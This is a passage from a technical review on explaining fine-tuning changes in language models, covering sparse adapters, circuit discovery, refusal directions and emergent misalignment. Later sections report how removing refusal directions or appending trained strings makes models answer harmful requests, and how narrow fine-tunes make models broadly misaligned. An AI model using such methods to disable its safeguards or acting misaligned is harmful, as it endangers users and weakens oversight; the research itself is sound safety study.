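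The bridging loss makes the adapter produce activations that the real model's later layers can use. When Hu and colleagues left it out, the activation error stayed very low, but predictions from a mix of the two models' layers got worse. As with compressed weights, a small numerical error did not guarantee the right behavior.

They studied two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and QwQ-32B, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts, about 380 million tokens.

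### What the adapters reproduce

For the 7B pair, top-1 error is the share of tokens at which a model's most likely next token differs from the fine-tuned model's.

| Model | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid: base MLPs, everything else fine-tuned | 28.5% |
| Adapter with 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| Adapter with 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| Skyline: hybrid with its MLPs trained directly | 8.5% |

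The skyline shows what ordinary MLP weights can achieve with the same training text. It does not reach zero, probably because DeepSeek trained the reasoning model on different and far more numerous transcripts. The sparsest adapter closes about three quarters of the distance from the hybrid to the skyline, and the densest closes nearly all of it. The change in computation is much sparser than the full computation, since these adapters use 0.1 to 10 active features, while transcoders that imitate a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200. Hu and colleagues describe this as an order of magnitude fewer.

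*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, where a dictionary matches an MLP's output, from replacement, where the whole model still works with the dictionary in place. Replacement is the harder test, and the adapters do fairly well on it. On the 32B pair, the adapted model nearly matched the reasoning model's accuracy on math and science benchmarks. On the 7B pair, the adapter with 1.4 active features averaged 55.2%, compared with 29.4% for the hybrid. However, 8.3% of the adapted model's responses broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the real model's.

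### What reasoning training changed

Hu and colleagues asked a language model to sort the features of this 7B adapter by the texts that activated them most. About 48% looked like features any language model would have, which respond to punctuation or promote common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in math, science or code, and only 9% related to distinctive reasoning behavior, such as expressing doubt or checking an earlier step. These percentages seem to leave out part of the dictionary, because the three groups add up to about 94% but contain only about 165,000 of its 229,000 features.

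A feature that responds to commas may only correct for a slight change in the scale or direction of something the base MLP already computed. Such features could make the list of changes longer without revealing any new mechanism.

The researchers removed each group from the full adapter and let the model answer benchmark questions again.

| Features removed | Number | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in response length (tokens) |
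|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16,200 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical | 64,500 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | 84,700 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that technical and general features affect accuracy more relative to length. In absolute terms, the much smaller reasoning group has the largest effect on both accuracy and length. Its effect on length is clear, but the differences in accuracy are small.

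### Tracing hesitation

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider an answer. In one example, the 7B reasoning model had correctly worked out that a sum was 70, but its most likely next word was still "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction back through the network with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to a result.

Most of the contribution came from features that promote hesitation words. These features depended on very few other adapter features, mainly ones that respond to prompt formatting, and otherwise on the base model. The graph showed no adapter feature that checks the answer or represents uncertainty. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model produce hesitation words automatically in response to signals the base model already computed, although the base model may itself do some checking.

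They then collected every feature of these two kinds in the adapter and found 4,812 that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 tied to fixed positions in the prompt's formatting. Together these 5,623 features make up about 2.5% of the dictionary.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without the 5,623 features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with only the formatting features | 0.2 |
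| Hybrid with only the hesitation-word features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 5.5 |

Removing these features makes "wait" rarer, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose most of them for promoting hesitation words. The interaction between the two groups is more informative, because neither has much effect alone. Adding both groups to the hybrid also restored about three quarters of the full adapter's response length, while changing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Removing both groups more than halved response length but left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%.

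The researchers also tested the real reasoning model by subtracting half of each feature's contribution. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell somewhat more. Subtracting the full contribution made the output incoherent. These results support the explanation, but only as a rough account of the real model.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* makes a similar separation, rebuilding the difference between the base and thinking models from directions that activate reasoning behaviors in the base model and a classifier that determines when to use each one.

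### Brief for each token, long in total

Hu and colleagues give the number of adapter parameters as 2 × layers × width × features per layer, because each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. They do not compare this with the size of the MLPs, so the comparison below is a new calculation. *Reviser (2026)* lists the model dimensions for both Qwen2.5 sizes, and *LLMs4All (2025)* notes that the Qwen2 family uses SwiGLU, a type of MLP with three weight matrices. The calculation ignores the small threshold terms.

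| | 7B pair | 32B pair |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 64 |
| Model width | 3,584 | 5,120 |
| MLP width | 18,944 | 27,648 |
| Adapter features per layer | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Numbers in the adapter | 1.64 billion | 10.7 billion |
| MLP weights | 5.70 billion | 27.2 billion |
| Adapter as a share of MLP weights | 29% | 40% |

The explanation for a single token is very short. The average of 1.4 active features appears to be per layer, as is usual for transcoders, so someone asking why the model wrote a particular word would have about 39 features to examine across the 28 layers. With 13 bits to name each feature and 7 for its strength, as in the code for GPT-2 activations, that comes to about 780 bits per token.

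The complete dictionary, stored as the 7B adapter, takes 26.3 billion bits at 16 bits per number. Li and colleagues' compression method for heavily trained models uses about two bits per weight, so the MLP update would take 11.4 billion bits. The dictionary may therefore be longer than a compressed copy of the change it explains. Rounding the adapter's numbers to seven bits would make the two about the same size, but the adapter might not work at that precision.

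The hesitation features alone contain about 40 million numbers (5,623 × 2 × 3,584). A rank-16 LoRA adapter on every matrix of a model with these dimensions happens to have almost exactly as many. Isolating one behavior has shortened the explanation by a factor of 41, but it is still too long for anyone to read.

These totals are upper limits, because the researchers chose the number of features in advance and did not search for the smallest dictionary that works. The nearly 5,000 features that promote four words probably overlap a great deal because of feature splitting, so a more compact description of the hesitation mechanism may well exist.

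A person would read a label for each feature rather than its numbers. At ten words per label and 238 words a minute, reading the labels for the whole 7B adapter would take about 160 hours, and reading those for the hesitation features would take about four hours. An auditor could manage the shorter list, but it would be faithful only to the extent that the labels were accurate.

### What stays outside the account

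Adapters do not explain changes to attention and embeddings (the vectors that represent individual tokens). These changes alone reduce top-1 error from 39.2% in the base model to 28.5% in the hybrid. They are not enough to produce reasoning behavior, which the hybrid rarely shows, but they may still be necessary, since the hesitation features were sufficient only in a model that already had the fine-tuned attention.

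*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access (2026)* reports that Qwen2.5-7B has 7.62 billion parameters, which leaves about 1.9 billion outside the MLPs. If an auditor had to list the fine-tuned values of all of these, the account would grow from 1.6 to 3.5 billion numbers. A sparse description of the attention changes might be much shorter, but Hu and colleagues leave this to future work.

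Their adapters also leave some error. Every training transcript was about math, code or science, so an adapter could miss a trigger that appears only in conversations about other topics, as could a parameter decomposition.

The labels are incomplete too. To score a feature, a language model describes the texts that activate it, and the test measures how well that description identifies new activating texts. Guessing would score about 0.50. On the texts that activate a feature most strongly, the 7B adapters scored 0.82 to 0.84, slightly above the 0.80 for the model's own neurons. On examples drawn evenly from all activating texts, they scored only 0.69 to 0.73. A label such as "expresses doubt" may fit a feature's strongest activations but not many of the weaker ones, which also affect the output.

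The small advantage over neurons also raises doubt about what the dictionary adds. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, many features of ordinary transcoders are "neurons in disguise". If that is also true of adapters, part of the 1.6 billion numbers may restate changes to individual neurons that an auditor could read directly from the weights.

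## Circuit discovery before and after fine-tuning

Circuit discovery looks for a small subset of a model's own parts, such as attention heads and MLPs, that produces a given behavior, whereas sparse dictionaries describe the model in terms of new parts. If researchers find a circuit for the same behavior in both the base and fine-tuned models, the difference between the two circuits is a candidate explanation of what fine-tuning changed.

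### Activation patching

The basic tool is activation patching, which applies the interchange intervention to one component at a time. A standard example is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which GPT-2 nearly always completes with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one with different names. They then repeat the clean run with one attention head's output copied from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" drops sharply, that head carries information about the names.

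Patching a head affects every later component that reads its output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that edge patching is more specific because it changes only what one component receives from another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges. Testing every edge exactly takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts, according to the formula in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025).

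Automatic methods reduce this work. ACDC goes backwards from the output, removing edges one by one and keeping those whose removal noticeably changes the result. Edge attribution patching estimates every edge's effect at once:

score of an edge ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∇L.

Here e is the activation the edge carries, and the gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss changes for small changes in e. If corruption raises a value by 2 and the loss rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, the estimation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, a refinement called EAP-IG averages it over several points between the clean and corrupted values. Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores.

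Researchers score a circuit by disabling everything outside it and comparing the result with the full model. If the full model scores "Mary" 4 units above "John" and the circuit alone scores it 3 units above, the circuit's faithfulness score is 75%. Although this score compares outputs, it tests a claim about the network's internals, namely that the parts outside the circuit are unnecessary.

### Wrappers around old abilities

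An early and influential result suggested that the two circuits might differ very little. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that a fine-tuned model often computes g(f(x)), where f is an ability of the base model and g is a small added transformation they call a wrapper. An explanation of the change would then only have to describe g to a receiver who already understands f.

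They trained small transformers to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were about the letter a and 0.1% were about the letter b. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a. A model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

The models did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. With a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a's and reduced accuracy on b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on intermediate activations, could still recover the number of a's. Retraining restored the old ability in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model pretrained on b instead.

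Jain and colleagues found something similar in small story-writing models fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. After one fine-tuning procedure, 12% of stories still had a twist, and thirty steps of retraining raised this to 56%. In a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining, the same number of steps raised the share from 12% to only 31%.

"Add one" is about as short as an explanation can be. But the researchers had built the shortcut into the training data, and when they trained without it at a larger learning rate, what the models attended to did change. The experiments show that some fine-tuning changes are very simple relative to the base model, but they don't show how common such changes are.

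### Similar components, different wiring

Later studies of language models also found that fine-tuning made only small additions to circuits, but they used tasks the base models already did well. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead used arithmetic tasks that the base model did badly. Fine-tuning with a rank-32 LoRA adapter raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B from 18% to 81% on addition and subtraction up to 300, and from 16% to 93% on number sequences.

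They used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each checkpoint, keeping 5% of the edges. Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks, even before fine-tuning, when the circuit reproduced mostly wrong answers. To measure change, they counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between successive checkpoints, divided that count by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over checkpoints. On the three tasks they highlight, this rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers.

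Part of this contrast may come from the counting method. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges connect only 156 heads and MLPs, plus the input and output. If a component counts as part of the circuit whenever any of its edges does, hundreds of edges can change before one component drops out. The rate also counts an edge twice if it leaves the circuit and returns, so it can exceed the net change.

There is some evidence that the edge changes are meaningful. Wang and colleagues reached 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300 when they gave larger LoRA ranks to the five layers with the most edge changes, compared with 77.5% when they gave the same extra ranks to five random layers.

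### How long is a circuit difference?

Wang and colleagues report change rates but not the overlap between the first and last circuits. The overlaps they report are between circuits for different tasks. The circuit for addition and subtraction shared 357 of its 1,000 strongest edges with the circuit for multiplication and division. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, 470 of the 1,000 strongest edges were also in the combined circuits for the separate steps.

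Suppose a receiver knows one circuit of 1,000 edges and needs to learn another. The sender must specify which edges to drop and which of the network's other edges to add. The calculation below assumes a network with as many edges as GPT-2 small. Pythia-1.4B has more, which would raise all the numbers.

| Edges the circuits share | Example | Bits to specify the second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Hypothetical | 1,400 |
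| 718 | Same model and task, resampled prompts | 3,200 |
| 470 | Two-step problems and their separate steps | 4,900 |
| 357 | Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 5,500 |
| First circuit unknown | | 6,400 |

Knowing the original circuit makes the new one much shorter to describe only when the two overlap heavily. If fine-tuning changes the connections as much as switching between types of arithmetic does, describing the difference takes nearly as many bits as listing the new circuit in full. A list of changed components would be much shorter, but it would leave out most of the change.

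The second row comes from a test of how stable circuits are when the model does not change. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of the same prompts and searched for a circuit on each. On average, two circuits had a Jaccard index (the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either) of 0.56. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each would then share 718, and sampling noise alone could produce a "difference" of 3,200 bits. Much of this noise comes from real variation among prompts, since edge effects differ considerably from prompt to prompt even when measured exactly.

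Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning therefore requires a baseline from repeated searches on each model. Wang and colleagues checked that their circuits stayed more stable under altered prompts than those of a randomly initialized network, but this doesn't show how much of the change between checkpoints is noise.

### Three fine-tunes and their shared heads

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of a model behind emergent misalignment. Besides the medical model described earlier, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on risky financial advice and on extreme-sports recommendations. For each model, they averaged the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts to get a direction associated with misalignment. They then replaced one attention head's output in the base model with that head's output from the fine-tuned model, and measured how far this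 turned the activation at layer 23 toward that direction. They had 368 candidate heads, 16 in each of the 23 earlier layers.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for all three models. Three random lists of five would almost never have even one head in common. Random lists are too easy a comparison, though, because heads just before layer 23 affect that layer most directly, the models had the same base, and all the test answers came from the medical model.

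Haseeb and Tahir then ran the test already described for the medical model on all three models, reverting the top five heads to their base-model outputs. For each model, they used ten random sets of heads from the same layers as controls.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads reverted | With random heads reverted | Share of misalignment left after reverting the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
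| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 59% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 25% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 27% |

The selected heads did better than every random set, and the answers remained coherent. But the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Its 95% interval is 2 to 20 percentage points for the medical model and 32 to 54 for the finance model.

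Between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment remained. The tracing results had already suggested that the heads were only part of the mechanism. On separate prompts, inserting all five heads into the base model had produced about 22% of the full shift toward the misalignment direction for medicine, 48% for finance and 52% for sports.

### Thirty-six bits

There are about 54.7 billion ways to choose five heads from 368, so naming one set takes log₂(54.7 billion) ≈ 36 bits. Naming all three sets separately takes 107 bits, and naming the three shared heads only once reduces this to about 71. All of these descriptions are shorter than even the 208-bit TinyLoRA update.

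The 36 bits specify where to intervene, and carrying out the intervention requires both models. They don't specify which words the heads attend to, what information the heads pass on, or how later layers turn it into harmful advice. The list may not even identify the weights that fine-tuning changed because, as Haseeb and Tahir point out, a head's output can differ when earlier layers send it different inputs.

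Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how strongly the second model preferred misaligned answers. The copied outputs recovered 59% to 119% of the effect of the second model's own heads. The heads therefore seem to function similarly in all three models, and one description might cover them all, but nobody has written it. That description would also have to explain the misalignment that remains after the heads are reverted.

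In MDL terms, the list has a very small L(M) because it leaves nearly everything to L(D|M). Attribution graphs, such as the one for hesitation words, at least show how one part affects the next.

### Faithfulness depends on the intervention

The effect of removing a component depends on what replaces it, which may be zeros, an average over many inputs or the value from one other input. Researchers may also patch either nodes or edges, at every position in the text or only at some.

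Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences like the example with John and Mary. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Other reasonable choices gave scores above 100%, where the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, or below 0%, where it ranks the wrong name higher.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 units above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 unit above it on another, while the circuit scores it 2 units above on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

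The choice of replacement can also change which circuit is correct. One of Miller and colleagues' test networks contains an edge that carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with zero breaks the network, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. The length of the circuit then depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the behavior.

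The same problem arises in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either, because those values hardly varied. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

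Haseeb and Tahir replace a head's output with the base model's output, which suits questions about fine-tuning because it removes only what fine-tuning changed. Setting the head to zero would also remove what it did before fine-tuning. The result still depends on the prompts and on the judge that labels answers as misaligned.

### More than one circuit can do the job

More than one circuit can reproduce a network's behavior perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one input was true. They found many circuits in it that reproduced the behavior without error. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations as a series of logical steps.

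In larger models, the circuit found depends on the search method. In the resampling study, Méloux and colleagues compared several settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a task that involves predicting later years. One setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with almost the same error. The two circuits shared only three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086.

Yavuz looked for alternative sets of neurons that could change a model's answer to a two-step question. In one question about the main character of *The Lion King*, the intermediate step is "Simba" and the right answer is "Scar". Copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler first-step question often made the model answer with the intermediate step. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of those 12 neurons. Four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B. Some questions had two subsets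 with no neurons in common that could each change the model's preferred answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where copying all 12 values changed the preferred answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

If a model has two routes to the same behavior, we cannot predict from an account of one route what happens when someone blocks it. A complete explanation therefore has to include both, even though having several sufficient circuits does not make the shortest one any longer. The misalignment left after reverting five heads could come from a few backup heads, which would take perhaps another 36 bits to name, or from small contributions throughout the network. Haseeb and Tahir's experiment cannot distinguish these cases.

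### Training a change to be local

Instead of searching for a small circuit afterwards, developers can train the change to fit into one. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, do this with a mask on the weight update:

W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW,

where each entry of M is 0 or 1 and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A weight with a 0 in the mask keeps its base-model value. The mask switches whole rows and columns on or off, so an entry stays on only if both its row and its column do. Training adjusts the mask and the update together, looking for the smallest mask that keeps the loss within a set budget.

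They tested three behaviors on four models and reported the mask's sparsity, the share of it that is off.

| Behavior | Sparsity | Behavior kept |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | Refusal rates of 88.5–98%, against 94–100% before masking |
| Always answering "I don't know" | 38–78% | 97.5–100% of answers |
| Writing like Shakespeare | 30–55% | About a third to two thirds of the style score |

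For refusal in an 8-billion-parameter model, masking a finished update reached only 28% to 34% sparsity, while training the update and mask together reached 81%, because the update has to adapt to the mask. An auditor who receives a finished model may therefore find that its update is spread widely, even though a much more compact update would produce nearly the same behavior.

Lin and colleagues suggest that sparsity could be a proxy for the description length of a behavioral change, and that diffuse behaviors such as style need more of the network. The loss budget was usually much stricter for style, so the comparison between behaviors is uneven. On Qwen3-0.6B, where refusal and style had the same budget, refusal reached 74% sparsity and style 41%, which supports the claim that style needs more of the network. But on Vicuna-7B, always answering "I don't know" reached only 38%, compared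 with 84% for refusal, although it is the simplest of the three behaviors to describe. Sparsity therefore seems to depend on the model and the training as well as on the complexity of the behavior.

The masks are also far from short descriptions. Even if 81% of the rows and 81% of the columns were off, about 3.5% of the weights could still change, which is about 280 million weights in a model with 8 billion. Lin and colleagues call the remaining part necessary by construction because removing it restores the base model, but this is true of any complete weight update, however large. Their method narrows down where the change can be, but someone would still have to work out what the remaining weights compute.

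## Single-direction explanations of misalignment and refusal

Perhaps the simplest mechanism proposed for a fine-tuning change is that training moved the model's activations along a single direction. In a model whose activation vectors each have 5,120 numbers, storing that direction at 16 bits per number takes 81,920 bits, or 10 kilobytes.

Researchers test such a claim with two interventions on the residual stream, the running activation vector that every layer reads and adds to. Let r be the direction and r̂ the same direction scaled to length 1. For an activation x,

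adding the direction gives x + αr,

removing it gives x − (r̂·x)r̂,

where α sets the strength. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), then r̂·x = 3, and removal leaves (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r̂.

The direction is sufficient if adding it to a model without the behavior produces the behavior, and necessary if removing it from a model with the behavior stops it. Neither result shows that the explanation is complete, because a direction that can cause misbehavior may account for only part of what a particular fine-tune did.

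### One direction for refusal

The best-known case is refusal, which chat models learn in safety training. To find a candidate direction, researchers average a model's activations over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did this for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

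A receiver who has the model can compute the direction from the example requests, so the sender can transmit those requests instead of the direction's numbers. A later study used 32 requests of each kind. If each request has 100 characters and a text compressor needs 2 bits per character, all 64 take 12,800 bits, less than a sixth of the 81,920 bits above.

### Several directions and cones

Later work found that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions by gradient descent instead of computing them from averages. The training favored directions that caused refusals when added and stopped them when removed, and it penalized directions whose removal changed answers to harmless requests.

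They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone of dimension N contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

of N perpendicular vectors. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

Perpendicular directions are not always independent, because removing one in an early layer can weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that can be removed without changing the others' strength at any layer, and found several. Removing more of them together made Gemma 2 2B answer more harmful requests, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the direction computed from averages.

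A direction found by gradient descent might control refusal even if the model doesn't normally use it. To check this, the researchers trained strings of text that weaken one of the independent directions when appended to a request. The strings got the model to answer 36% of harmful requests, about as many as removing the direction did, so input text alone can weaken that direction. Specifying five directions takes five times as many numbers as specifying one, which is still a short list.

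### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example because a request is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

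Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often models refused. In Gemma 2 9B, refusals rose to between 92% and 100% on requests the model should refuse, and to between 93% and 100% on harmless ones. At that strength almost everything triggers a refusal, so the test can hardly distinguish the directions. The directions did produce differently worded refusals, such as moral objections, legal warnings or expressions of confusion.

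Removing the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals on one test set, but 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories were still refused. On another set, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87%. The size of the safety direction's effect differs between the two tests, but in both it leaves many refusals unexplained.

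Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. A single vector captures much of what determines whether a model refuses, but little about why it refuses.

Joad and colleagues cite evidence that models refuse some requests even before chat training, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in their base versions. Chat training may therefore have strengthened an existing refusal mechanism, which would make the change easier to describe than refusal as a whole.

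### What further fine-tuning does to refusal

*RefusalGuard* (2026) attributes the loss of refusal after further fine-tuning to drift and distortion in a low-dimensional structure. If a single direction fully explained refusal, its movement should predict how refusal changes.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, 2026) tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model on programming, German summarization and science questions in sequence. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples and trained the model either to give the supplied answers, which were mostly refusals, or to match its original predictions on those examples.

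| Training | Mistral: cosine with original refusal direction | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Llama: refusals eliminated by removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 52.1% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% | 65% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 0.72 | 1.0% | 6% |
| Tasks and original predictions | 0.98 | 46.7% | 71% |

In Mistral, two kinds of training rotated the refusal direction by almost the same amount, yet one model answered 70% of harmful requests and the other 1%. An auditor could not have identified the safer model from the amount of rotation alone.

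The Llama results are a stronger objection. After training on supplied answers, the model still had a measurable refusal direction, but removing it eliminated only 6% of refusals. Refusal may have come to depend on more directions, or on one the researchers missed because they always extracted it at the same layer and position. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift both. In a model fine-tuned on medical data, adding the original direction at the new layer restored much of the model's resistance to one automated attack.

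### A rank-1 adapter is enough for emergent misalignment

The single-direction account of emergent misalignment starts from the finding that very small updates can cause it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, "down to single rank-1 adapters". Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training a single rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice.

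If the adapted layer writes directly to the residual stream, a rank-1 adapter is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. It always adds the same direction b, scaled by a·x.

Training with more freedom may not rely on a single direction, even though one can be enough. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposed that a small adapter has little room to learn a specific skill, so it amplifies a personality the model already has. In tests of 18 ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at around rank 50. This fits the idea that a large adapter can learn the narrow skill instead, but only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions produced most of the effect.

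### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A rank-1 adapter could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more generally. The vector a would respond only to medical questions, and b would stay inactive everywhere else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a narrow solution exists and that a linear direction can represent it. They had to add a KL-divergence penalty to the training loss to obtain it. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on different harmful datasets led to the same linear representation of general misalignment.

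Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions and found that the general one had a lower loss, was more robust to perturbations, and had more influence on the kind of text found in pretraining data. These are reasons to expect ordinary training to produce the general solution, even though the training examples concern only one subject. In a pre-registered survey, experts had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

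If both solutions are single directions, they take the same number of values to write out, so that number does not explain the preference for the general solution. The general solution would be shorter under an encoding that assigns short codes to directions the base model uses often. It is also more robust, so its values could be rounded more coarsely. These are inferences from the findings, since Soligo and colleagues did not measure the length of either solution in bits.

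In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned in general while reaching a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' account, although varying the schedule is a weaker way to search than adding a penalty aimed at the narrow solution.

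### Persona features and persona vectors

The general direction may represent a character. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice may make them imitate a malicious one more strongly. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o and showed that steering it controls emergent misalignment.

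In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this to four open models. They fine-tuned each model separately on harmful answers and on correct answers from the same domain, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. They then chose about 30 features per model from those whose activity differed most, picking ones with relevant descriptions, such as sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to bypass safety rules. For a fifth of these features, strengthening the feature in models trained on correct answers caused misalignment.

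The strongest result came from a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Strengthening it made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning never made more than 35% misaligned. In the other three models, random features from the same lists produced an average of at most 0.2% misaligned answers.

But no single persona covered all the misbehavior. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features produced different kinds of answers to the same prompt: declarations of world domination, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization. How much fine-tuning had changed a feature did not predict how well that feature caused misalignment. How well a feature caused misalignment also did not predict how well it could stop misalignment, so the two tests can lead to different explanations of the same model.

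Persona vectors are a simpler version of the idea. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues derived these vectors by comparing a model's activations under evil and kind system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along them.

### A structure that exists before fine-tuning

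*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) separates sufficiency from completeness most clearly. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice on the same answers, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected only how the model represented the speaker. For each of four domains, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference. The sets of directions from different domains overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would.

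Nadaf extracted all of this structure from the model as it was before any harmful fine-tuning, then used it in several interventions, with random directions as controls.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add it to the base model | Misaligned answers rise with strength, from 0% to 45.4% |
| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0% |
| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning | 36% of the misalignment disappears |
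| Prevent weight changes along it during fine-tuning | 26.6% of answers misaligned, against 26.7% without the restriction |

The structure is sufficient for misalignment and seems necessary for it to form, but removing the structure afterwards leaves nearly two thirds of the misalignment in place. What remains may depend on other mechanisms, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention. The share removed is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%.

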